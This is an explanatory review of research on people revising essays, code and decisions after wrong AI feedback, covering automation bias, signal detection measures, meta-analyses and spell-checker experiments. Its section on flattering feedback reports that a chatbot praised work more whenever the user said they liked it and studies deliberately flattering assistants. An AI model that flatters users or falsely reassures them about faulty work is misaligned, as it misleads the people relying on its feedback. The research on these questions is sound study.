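# When People Revise Their Work on Wrong AI Feedback

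## What counts as wrong feedback, and how its harm is measured

People now often revise essays, programs and medical orders with comments from an AI system. Some of those comments are wrong, and following them can make the work worse. Researchers in aviation, medicine, education and software engineering have tried to measure how often this happens, but they use different terms and define the harm in partly different ways.

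Suppose a student writing up a drug trial drafts the sentence "The trial found no significant difference in deaths between the two groups." An AI writing assistant marks it as vague and proposes "The trial proved that the drug does not affect the risk of death," which she accepts. She has replaced a correct sentence with a claim the trial cannot show, because a trial can easily miss a real difference, especially a small one.

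### Terms

The student is the *reviser*, the person who receives feedback on a piece of work and decides what to change. Feedback is *valid* if following it would improve the work and *invalid* if it would make the work worse. The assistant's mark on her sound sentence is a *false alarm*, a criticism of something that is right. The assistant's rewrite is a *wrong fix*, a proposed change that is mistaken.

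Feedback can identify a real problem but suggest a wrong fix. If a writer writes "Patients takes 5 mg a day" and the assistant suggests "Patients take 5 g a day", the complaint about grammar is correct, but the fix multiplies the dose by a thousand. A writer who accepts the complaint and makes her own correction improves the text, so a study that scores each comment only as right or wrong will misclassify this case.

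*False reassurance* is approval or praise for something wrong. Suppose a writer's methods section gives 412 patients and her results section 421, and the assistant compliments her on consistent figures. She will probably leave the mismatch alone. Silence can do the same damage if she takes it as approval.

A *harmful adoption* is a change that a reviser makes because of invalid feedback and that makes the work worse. People also make their work worse on their own, and those changes do not count.

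*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. In the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a false alarm or a wrong fix. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, which false reassurance makes more likely.

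*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the first term because it implies that the operator is at fault and leads to the wrong remedy, usually more training. They describe how a tool can cause errors even when nobody trusts it too much. For example, a tool that raises many false alarms takes up a radiologist's time, and the hurried radiologist then searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. The objection is fair, so *overreliance* is best used to describe what people did without implying why.

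Studies use the same label for opposite errors, so a reader can mistake a finding for its reverse. In research on spelling and grammar checkers, a "false positive" is a correct phrase that the software flags as wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the term the same way, for an alert against a safe medicine. But in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) and *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, 2024), a false positive is a wrong answer that the system marks as right. The meanings differ because a "positive" is whatever the system looks for, which is errors for a checker and correct answers for a grader. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses "false alarm rate" for the rate at which people follow incorrect advice, which is an error by the person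 rather than the AI. From here on, "false alarm" means feedback that something right is wrong, and "false reassurance" means feedback that something wrong is right, whatever terms the source uses.

### The net effect of a batch of suggestions

Feedback usually arrives with valid and invalid suggestions mixed together, so its effect on the work is a sum. Let q be the share of suggestions that are invalid. Revisers accept valid suggestions at a rate a_v and invalid ones at a rate a_i. A valid change improves the work by g on average, and an invalid change costs h. The net effect per suggestion is then

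(1 − q)·a_v·g − q·a_i·h

Suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions, three of them invalid, and the reviser accepts 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. Let g, the gain from each valid change, be 1. On average, the valid changes improve the draft by 7 × 0.8 × 1 = 5.6, and the reviser makes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 harmful changes. If each harmful change lowers the draft's quality by 2, the total loss is 3.6 and the draft ends up 2.0 better. If each lowers it by 4, the total loss is 7.2 and the draft ends up 1.6 worse. The gains and losses balance when each harmful change lowers quality by about 3.1. The assistant and the reviser behave identically in both cases, so a study that counts harmful changes without measuring how harmful each one is would produce the same result for both.

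Even in the favourable case, about a quarter of the changes the reviser accepts (1.8 of 7.4) are harmful, though the work can still improve on average.

The same sum applies to advice on a yes-or-no decision, with g and h both equal to 1 because a decision is either right or wrong. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, so advice can help or hurt only when the two disagree. They analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. In 21% of cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people switched to its answer 34% of the time. In 13% of cases it disagreed and was wrong, and people switched 20% of the time. So in every hundred decisions, advice corrected about seven and made between two and three wrong. People did better with the AI on average, although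 more than a quarter of their switches were for the worse.

An older experiment shows how large the hidden loss can be. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events on their instruments. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and for another six it recommended something that conflicted with the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always correct and that the aid could be wrong.

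The aided group gave about five more correct responses overall than the unaided group (88.67 against 83.68), but this total conceals the harm done when the aid failed. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided group gave 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 5.6 correct responses for the aided group and 11.8 for the unaided group on the twelve events where the aid failed. Aided students missed 2.44 of the six events where the aid was silent, against 0.18 for unaided students, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations.

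Averages can also hide harm to some people. Earlier studies had found that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was helpful or neutral on average. Alberdi and colleagues' analysis found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for other combinations of reader and case.

The formula so far covers only suggestions that a reviser can accept. False reassurance proposes no change to accept, so its harm needs a separate term. For a whole draft, let R be the number of real errors that the feedback wrongly approves, m₁ the rate at which revisers leave such errors in place with the feedback, m₀ the rate without it, and k the harm from each error left. The extra harm is R·(m₁ − m₀)·k. Subtracting m₀ excludes the errors that people would have missed without the feedback.

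Lyell and colleagues give an idea of how much a missing warning can increase errors, though they studied prescribing rather than drafts. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous medicine. The students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios without computer support, and in 77.8% when the support system failed to flag it. In each of the scenarios with the faulty system, it also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, so some of the increase may come from distraction rather than from trusting the lack of a warning.

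The earlier example has two passed errors, each with a loss of 2. If the difference is 0.3, the extra loss is 0.3 × 2 × 2 = 1.2, which reduces the gain from 2.0 to 0.8.

### Telling valid from invalid

*Discrimination* is how much more often a reviser accepts valid feedback than invalid feedback. An overall acceptance rate does not measure it, because someone who accepted suggestions at random could have the same 74% rate as the reviser in the worked example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, likewise notes that a user who follows every recommendation from an accurate system may perform well and still be merely complying.

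Subtracting one rate from the other (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2) is better, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain why the result still depends on both how well people tell two kinds of item apart and how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, treats each yes-or-no judgement as a comparison with a threshold. Applied to feedback, it assumes that each suggestion seems more or less sound to the reviser, and that she accepts those that pass her threshold. Valid suggestions seem sounder on average, but some invalid ones seem sounder than some valid ones. If she lowers her threshold, she accepts more of both without getting any better at telling them apart.

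The theory measures the distance between the average impression of valid suggestions and that of invalid ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(a_v) − z(a_i)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. In the example, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. A d′ of 0 means the reviser cannot tell valid suggestions from invalid ones. At a d′ of 2 with a neutral threshold, she would accept 84% of valid suggestions and 16% of invalid ones.

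A separate number, c = −0.5·[z(a_v) + z(a_i)], measures how readily a reviser accepts suggestions in general. A negative c means a low threshold for accepting them. The reviser in the example has a c of about −0.55. The table compares her with three others who receive the same ten suggestions.

| Reviser | a_v | a_i | Accepted overall | d′ | c | Net if h = 2 | Net if h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
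| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.60 | 74% | 0.59 | −0.55 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.74 | 0.74 | 74% | 0 | −0.64 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Discerning | 0.95 | 0.25 | 74% | 2.32 | −0.49 | +5.2 | +3.7 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.20 | 34% | 0.59 | +0.55 | +1.6 | +0.4 |

Three of these people have the same acceptance rate but very different results. The cautious reviser judges feedback no better than the one in the worked example, but she accepts less of it. This leaves her slightly worse off when bad changes do little harm, but it saves her draft when they do a lot. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how much harm bad changes do and on whether the person or the AI is usually correct. In the model of Berger and colleagues, taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when it is less accurate.

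Real figures suggest that people who are poor at telling sound advice from flawed advice can accept either too much or too little of it. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students who only had to click accept or reject on AI suggestions for their own drafts accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.49 and a c of about −0.63. The switching rates of 34% and 20% in the decision datasets give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. So the students accepted suggestions too readily, the decision-makers kept their own answers too often, and neither group was good at telling which advice deserved acceptance. The comparison is rough because both sets of rates pool many people, and the decision-makers were responding to advice that contradicted an answer they already held.

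The threshold can also move without a detectable change in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. These people became more willing to say that the theme was present, which changed their mix of errors, but neither their overall accuracy nor their d′ differed significantly from that of people without AI. In this study, d′ measured skill at the task, not at judging the advice.

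Confusing how well people tell right feedback from wrong with how readily they reject feedback leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as the workday goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold for calling an item faulty, and remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Similarly, a warning label on an AI assistant may make revisers better at telling right feedback from wrong, or only more suspicious of all feedback.

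The formula for d′ assumes that people's impressions of valid and invalid suggestions follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers cannot test this assumption with accept-or-reject data, and if it is false, d′ changes with the threshold for accepting a suggestion. Small differences in d′ between studies with very different acceptance rates therefore deserve little weight.

### What a study needs in order to show harm

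To show that adopting wrong feedback did harm, researchers have to know what was right, what the work looked like before and after the feedback, and what people would have done without it. Few study designs provide all of this equally well.

Researchers know which advice is wrong when they use a *planted error*, a mistake they put into the advice on purpose. Lyell and colleagues chose one medicine per list that was plainly dangerous for that patient, had a pharmacist rate the severity of each error, and made sure that everything else on the list was safe. Wrong feedback on writing is harder to define, because whether a suggestion helps can depend on what the writer wants. Tao and colleagues therefore had the AI produce four definite kinds of flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. They checked 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that 147 matched the design.

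Planting errors makes a study less realistic. Half of the researchers' suggestions were flawed, far more than they would expect from a current model, and they warn against reading their acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. A planted-error study can estimate a_i under its own conditions but cannot estimate q, because its designers chose that value. Studies of naturally occurring feedback can measure q, but someone has to decide afterwards which comments were invalid, as the human coders of Dey and colleagues did.

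The state of the work before the feedback matters because people can reach the same final answer from different starting points. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts with a correct decision, receives wrong advice and changes the decision. If someone was already wrong and the AI gives the same wrong answer, this does not show that they relied on it. Some common measures do not account for correctness, so they cannot distinguish changes that improve the work from changes that make it worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of these: the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it on a scale. Revision tasks make the starting point easier to establish because the draft preserves it.

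Comparing versions from before and after feedback does not show what caused a change. In the prescribing experiment, students made 1,049 errors, of which 314 were unrelated to the planted mistakes or the alerts; most of these 314 were copying slips. Students left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios when the system raised a false alarm about it, and in 7.4% when there were no alerts, so the false alarms accounted for about 57 percentage points. Measuring false reassurance requires the same kind of comparison, because the error is present both before and after, and the text looks the same whether the reviser trusted the system or would have missed the error alone. The comparison can come from a separate group or, as in this experiment, from the same people working without support.

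Acceptance alone also does not show how much harm the feedback did. Tao and colleagues recorded which suggestions students accepted, and the AI then rewrote the drafts accordingly, but the researchers did not assess whether the drafts got better or worse. Their data therefore give a_i but not h. A student who accepts an irrelevant data source may end up with one superfluous sentence, or with an analysis that no longer tests her hypothesis.

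## Why people accept wrong advice: theories and pooled reviews

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions for their own drafts. They may have failed to check the suggestions, thought that checking was not worth the effort, trusted the confident wording, or known too little to see the flaw. Psychologists have proposed versions of all four explanations, but their evidence comes mostly from advice on decisions, not comments on drafts. Which explanation is right matters because it affects which invalid suggestions a reviser is likely to accept.

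### Automation bias

Mosier and Skitka proposed in 1996 that people rely too much on automation because they think too little, using its output as a shortcut. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested the idea with the 80 students in the simulated aircraft. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Those with the automated aid could check it by looking at another part of the same screen.

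The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, but the students estimated about 82% for each. Too much faith in its accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why they followed 65% of its wrong recommendations and missed so many of the events it failed to announce. Skitka found that students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44).

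In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Neither having a second crew member nor being told they must verify every recommendation made a significant difference to how often they followed wrong recommendations or missed events the aid did not announce. When Skitka's team explained these two kinds of error beforehand, students followed 2.59 of six wrong recommendations instead of 3.84, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The two kinds of error therefore probably have partly different causes.

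Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports similar mistakes by professional pilots. In a simulator, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

If revisers behave like these pilots, a writer may accept a wrong figure even though the right one is in her own table. She will also search less carefully for errors in paragraphs the assistant left unmarked. A co-author may not help much.

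### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits, and accept it unchecked when checking takes too much effort. They reject the view that overreliance is an inevitable feature of human thinking.

A small calculation makes the idea more precise. Let q again be the share of suggestions that are invalid and h the harm from accepting one, and let s be the chance that a check exposes an invalid suggestion. For someone who would otherwise accept everything, a check is worth making if its cost is below

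q·s·h

With q = 0.3, s = 0.5 and h = 2, a check is worth 0.3. If the AI improves until only 3% of its suggestions are invalid, a check is worth 0.03, and a reviser may reasonably stop checking. Before, she accepted half of the invalid suggestions, or 15 in every hundred suggestions overall. Now she accepts all of them, but that is only 3 in every hundred. A study that measured only the share of invalid suggestions she accepts would find her twice as gullible, although invalid suggestions now do much less harm to her drafts.

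Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions in small mazes, which they could easily solve themselves, or in medium mazes, where the researchers had predicted it would. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard and following a drawn line was much easier, the path reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to check and helped less. When the researchers paid more for correct answers, people followed fewer wrong suggestions, which is hard to explain if overreliance is purely involuntary.

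The theory also fits an unexpected finding about when automation bias occurs. Researchers had associated it with multitasking, as in flying a plane, but a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it in single tasks too, typically diagnosis, where checking the advice was complicated.

So a reviser should catch a misspelled name more often than an invented reference, because she can check the name at a glance. She should also be more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences for her. The maze experiments probably overstate how much explanations help, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that exposed the mistake. A writing assistant's explanation of a wrong fix may be as mistaken as the fix.

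Effort also does little for a reviser who cannot recognise the error when she looks at it (her s is close to zero). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Similarly, a student who accepts a plausible but wrong statistical test may have thought about it carefully but lacked the knowledge to reject it.

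### Polished wording and anchoring

People who write clear, well-organised arguments usually understand their subject, so readers treat good writing as evidence of understanding. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, call such cues "mental proofs". Generative AI can produce these cues even when the content is wrong. If readers still treat them as evidence, people revising their work will accept a wrong fix more often when its wording is assured than when it is clumsy.

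There is little direct evidence that polish makes people more likely to accept errors. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write about a short story and found that those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it. But the researchers had made sure that all the AI text was accurate, so the result cannot show that polish makes people accept errors. In a more relevant experiment that they cite, Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept incorrect answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the exact wording.

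Anchoring is a simpler explanation. People start from the figure or judgement they have been given, whoever supplied it, and adjust it too little. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) applies the idea to software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. A teacher who sees "AI content: 87%" before reading the essay may judge all of it from that starting point.

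If anchoring is the cause, people should do better when they form their own view first. A 2026 experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, is consistent with this. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first had 0.58 times the odds of answering correctly compared with trainees without AI. For example, if 60% of unaided answers were correct, about 46% would be correct with the misleading advice. Trainees who made their own judgement first did about as well as those without AI, but these two groups followed different steps, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the advice.

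The account based on the effort of checking can also explain this result, because someone who has already worked out an answer has done much of the checking. Revisers are in a similar position with sentences they have thought about. Both accounts suggest that a false alarm about such a sentence should do less damage than a wrong fix containing a figure they never worked out.

### Why people also reject good advice

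Research on advice between people, by psychologists such as Yaniv and Kleinberger, has mostly found that people move too little from their first estimate after hearing someone else's. In her doctoral thesis on automation bias in prescribing, Kate Goddard describes this preference for one's own opinion as a robust finding and overreliance on advice as much less investigated.

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

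w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the adviser is as accurate as she is and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging lets the errors partly cancel. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her expected squared error is w² + (1 − w)² times what it would be if she ignored the advice. This multiplier is 0.5 at the best weight and 0.58 at a weight of 0.3, so moderate discounting still gives her most of the benefit. A reviser who has to accept or reject an edit cannot compromise, so if she gives a good edit too little credit, she rejects it and loses the whole improvement.

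According to Goddard, people tend to find automation more credible than a human adviser at first, but this can make its errors more noticeable, and trust may then drop sharply. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, add that the first failure can be particularly damaging to trust. The resulting reluctance to use an automated adviser, even a good one, is called algorithm aversion. However, the evidence that people treat human and machine advice differently is mixed. Madhavan and Wiegmann, cited by Goddard, found no overall difference in how much people depended on an adviser when they believed it was human and when they believed it was automated.

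One person can rely on an AI too much and too little while revising the same draft. A writer who knows little statistics might accept a wrong statistical correction. If she then notices that the assistant invented a reference, she might dismiss its later comments, including a correct one about her sample size.

A person's prior opinions also matter. Yaniv found that people give more weight to advice that is close to what they already think, and that this effect was particularly strong among the more knowledgeable. A wrong fix that changes one number in a familiar sentence may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong rewrite of the whole paragraph. Romeo and Conti point out that people who are sure of themselves and know little about AI may also rely too much on a system that confirms their beliefs and too little on one that could correct them. False reassurance would easily mislead such people.

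A reviser who cannot reliably tell valid suggestions from invalid ones will accept some invalid suggestions and reject some valid ones, even if her trust in the AI never changes. If she trusts the AI less, she will accept fewer invalid suggestions but reject more valid ones.

### How alerts cause errors without complacency

A faulty tool can harm the work of someone who does not trust it too much, as with the hurried radiologist described by Alberdi and colleagues. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) lists several other ways this happens. People who get many false alarms may learn to ignore alerts, including correct ones. Handling the alerts adds to their mental load, and attending to one item can make them miss the next. In Zheng and colleagues' study of mammogram reading, a higher rate of false prompts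 led readers to miss more possible cancers in areas the software had not marked.

An assistant that questions twenty correct commas could have the same effect on an editor. She might reject all twenty suggestions but miss a wrong date in the same paragraph, and a count of harmful adoptions would still be zero.

Gadala and colleagues also disagree with a common interpretation of a spell-checking experiment by Galletta and colleagues. Good spellers with a spell checker were more likely to miss the errors it had failed to mark than good spellers without one, while weaker spellers were less affected. Galletta's team blamed laziness or overreliance. Another explanation is that a good speller hesitates over a doubtful word and takes the lack of a mark to mean it is correct, whereas a weak speller would have missed the error anyway. Research on mammograms supports this explanation, since computer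 prompts made the better readers, but not the weaker ones, worse at finding difficult cancers.

In their own experiment, Gadala and colleagues asked 47 people to correct spelling in easier and harder passages. A simulated checker highlighted suspect words without proposing corrections, and the researchers varied its sensitivity. The best setting depended on the person's ability and the passage. For more able editors on easier passages, a more sensitive checker reduced errors by 30%, even though greater sensitivity brings more false alarms. People were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so revisers who choose their own setting may not pick the one that helps them most.

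### What the pooled reviews found

Reviews that combine many studies can show whether these effects are common. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the best-known review of that subject and concentrates on software that advises clinicians. Romeo and Conti later reviewed automation bias in modern AI. Two larger meta-analyses measured how well people perform with AI overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. The same team then built a system in which AI agents find the studies, extract the data and update the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI as of October 2026.

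The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A dash means the review has no main finding on that factor.

| Review | Evidence | Effect | Expertise | Workload | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard and colleagues | 74 studies | Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% | Mixed | Higher workload increases reliance | Confidence in one's own decision reduces reliance |
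| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | +0.64 against people alone; −0.23 against the better of person and AI | No significant effect of participant type | — | No significant effect of showing the AI's confidence |
| Romeo and Conti | 35 studies, 19,774 participants | No pooled effect | Explanations may mislead less experienced professionals in particular | Demanding explanations can reinforce misplaced trust | High confidence can strengthen reliance on AI that agrees |
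| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes | +0.53 against people alone; −0.35 against the better of person and AI | Crowdworkers gained less than others | — | — |

The 26% in the first row is a relative increase. If clinicians made the wrong decision in 20% of cases without support, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) cites another figure from Goddard's work that is closer to harmful adoption. Clinicians gave up a correct decision for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time.

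Both figures are much lower than the 65% in the flight simulator, where the students were busy with another task and had not first made their own decision. The two figures are also uncertain. Lyell and Coiera found large differences in how studies report automation bias, and few studies tested whether it was statistically significant compared with a control group.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* summarises evidence from Goddard and colleagues that people rely on technology less as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but that growing familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its errors.

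The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helps people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

It is tempting to read that shortfall as the cost of overreliance, but often it is the cost of rejecting good advice. When a person makes the final decision and each answer is either right or wrong,

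accuracy of person with AI − accuracy of AI alone = wrong AI answers corrected − right AI answers rejected

with both terms on the right as shares of all cases. The 2024 paper describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. For every hundred reviews, then, people rejected four more right answers than the number of wrong ones they corrected. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

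In the meta-analysis, people working with AI did better on average than either alone when people were the stronger party (effect size +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, expertise in the particular task may protect a reviser from wrong advice, even though broad categories such as "professional" made no significant difference.

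These results apply only loosely to revision. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options. When people created something, the human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.19), but that estimate was based on 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero.

The two analyses also differ on explanations. The earlier one found no significant effect, whereas the later one found that people gained more from AI that explained its advice. The later result comes from an exploratory comparison between studies and has at least two possible causes. Explanations may help people catch errors, as in the largest mazes, or they may persuade people to accept more advice, which raises average performance whenever the advice is mostly right. Overall performance cannot show which is responsible, because it does not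 measure what people did when the AI was wrong.

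## Experiments with writers and students

Few researchers have put errors into feedback on a text and then checked what happened to the text. The 2005 spell-checking experiment by Galletta and colleagues is an early and direct example.

### False alarms from a language checker

Galletta's team gave 65 students a business letter to edit in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five real errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on university admission tests. They counted the errors in each edited letter, including those that students had introduced into correct passages.

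On the errors it flagged correctly, the checker worked as its makers intended. Without it, weaker writers did much worse than stronger ones, but when both groups used it, they did about equally well.

The false alarms harmed both stronger and weaker writers. With the checker off, the two groups did about equally well on the passages it would wrongly flag. Both groups spoiled more of these passages with the checker on, and verbal ability made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the false alarms to fool only the weaker writers.

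One of their examples suggests why a good command of English may not help. "Multiple regression was run" is correct, because multiple regression is a single statistical method. The checker suggests changing "regression" to "regressions" and, if the writer accepts, "was" to "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but means that several analyses were run instead of one. The second suggestion is valid once the writer has accepted the first, and the checker then flags nothing more. To reject the first suggestion, an editor has to know the statistical term or what the author meant. The students were editing a letter they had not written, so they may have been easier to mislead than its author.

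With the checker on, stronger writers failed to correct about twice as many of the errors it missed as they did with it off, which brought them down to the level of the weaker writers.

### Everyday users of spell-checkers

People who rely on a checker every day might also become worse at finding errors without it. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for this effect in 88 native English speakers. Participants could not use a spell-checker during the experiment. They listened to 50 sentences and typed the missing word in each. The program then underlined their misspellings in red, and they could click on any of them to see the correct spelling. They immediately retook the same test, then answered yes or no to whether they used spell-checking tools in their daily work or studies.

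Metacognitive awareness is awareness and control of one's own thinking. Wei and Nishimoto measured it as the share of first-test errors that a person both clicked on and spelled correctly the second time, then split the participants into two groups at the median. The table shows the average number of errors on the second test.

| | Uses spell-checkers daily | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |
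| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |

Only the difference in the low-awareness group was statistically significant, and everyday users did not do better in either group. The difference could mean that spell-checkers damage the spelling of less aware people, or that poor spellers are more likely to use them. Wei and Nishimoto accept that the second explanation is possible, but they argue that it should produce a difference in both groups.

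That argument is weak because of how the researchers formed the groups. People with high awareness went from 6.32 errors on the first test to 1.34 on the second, so about 21% of their errors remained. People with low awareness went from 9.09 to 5.48, so about 60% remained. Suppose everyday users in both groups start with 10 errors and everyone else starts with 5, only because poor spellers like spell-checkers. On the second test, the gap would be about 3 errors in the low-awareness group and about 1 in the high-awareness group. The tool would then appear to harm only people with low awareness, even though it had harmed no one. The researchers adjusted for first-test errors in a separate analysis, but that analysis did not include tool use.

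People in this experiment differed widely in whether they looked at feedback at all. The high-awareness group clicked on 98% of their marked errors and the low-awareness group on 19%. Every correction was right, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to wrong ones. Someone who ignores most marks will rarely accept a wrong fix but will also gain little from the valid ones.

### Flattering feedback

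A checker reassures writers when it flags nothing, while a chatbot can tell them that their draft is good. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to be objective, one to be mildly flattering and one to be strongly flattering, and gave the fourth no such instruction.

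They first tested how the four versions judged arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user added that they "really like" the work, the version without instructions gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, and the objective version did so in 65.2%. If the remark had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. So a writer who says she likes her draft is likely to get more praise for it, whatever its quality.

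In the writing experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. They wrote a first draft alone, asked one of the four assistants for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft. The assistants could comment on the draft but not rewrite it.

The evidence that flattery makes people revise less is weak. People who worked with the objective assistant lengthened their emails by 14.65 words on average, significantly more than the 6.69 words added by those with the mildly flattering one. If flattery discouraged revision, people with the strongly flattering assistant should have added the fewest words, but they added 8.78, almost the same as the 8.88 added with the uninstructed one. The amount of text people changed, including deletions and replacements, did not differ significantly between the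 four groups.

Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had commented on them. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points in every group, and final quality did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.959).

This null result limits how much harm flattery could have done here. For the strongly flattering assistant, the 95% confidence interval for the final score, relative to the uninstructed assistant, runs from −0.114 to +0.186. A loss of half a point on emails like these is therefore implausible, but the experiment could have missed a loss of 0.11, which would be 40% of the 0.285 points that people gained with the uninstructed assistant. The uninstructed assistant is also a poor stand-in for one that does not flatter, since it agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three tests.

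A larger version of the experiment would still not measure the harm of false reassurance. Naveed and Fain planted no errors in the drafts, so nobody knows how often an assistant praised a real fault. All four assistants were allowed to point out problems with grammar, clarity and missing content, so even the flattering ones may have mentioned the most important faults. Everyone received AI feedback, so there was no unaided group for comparison.

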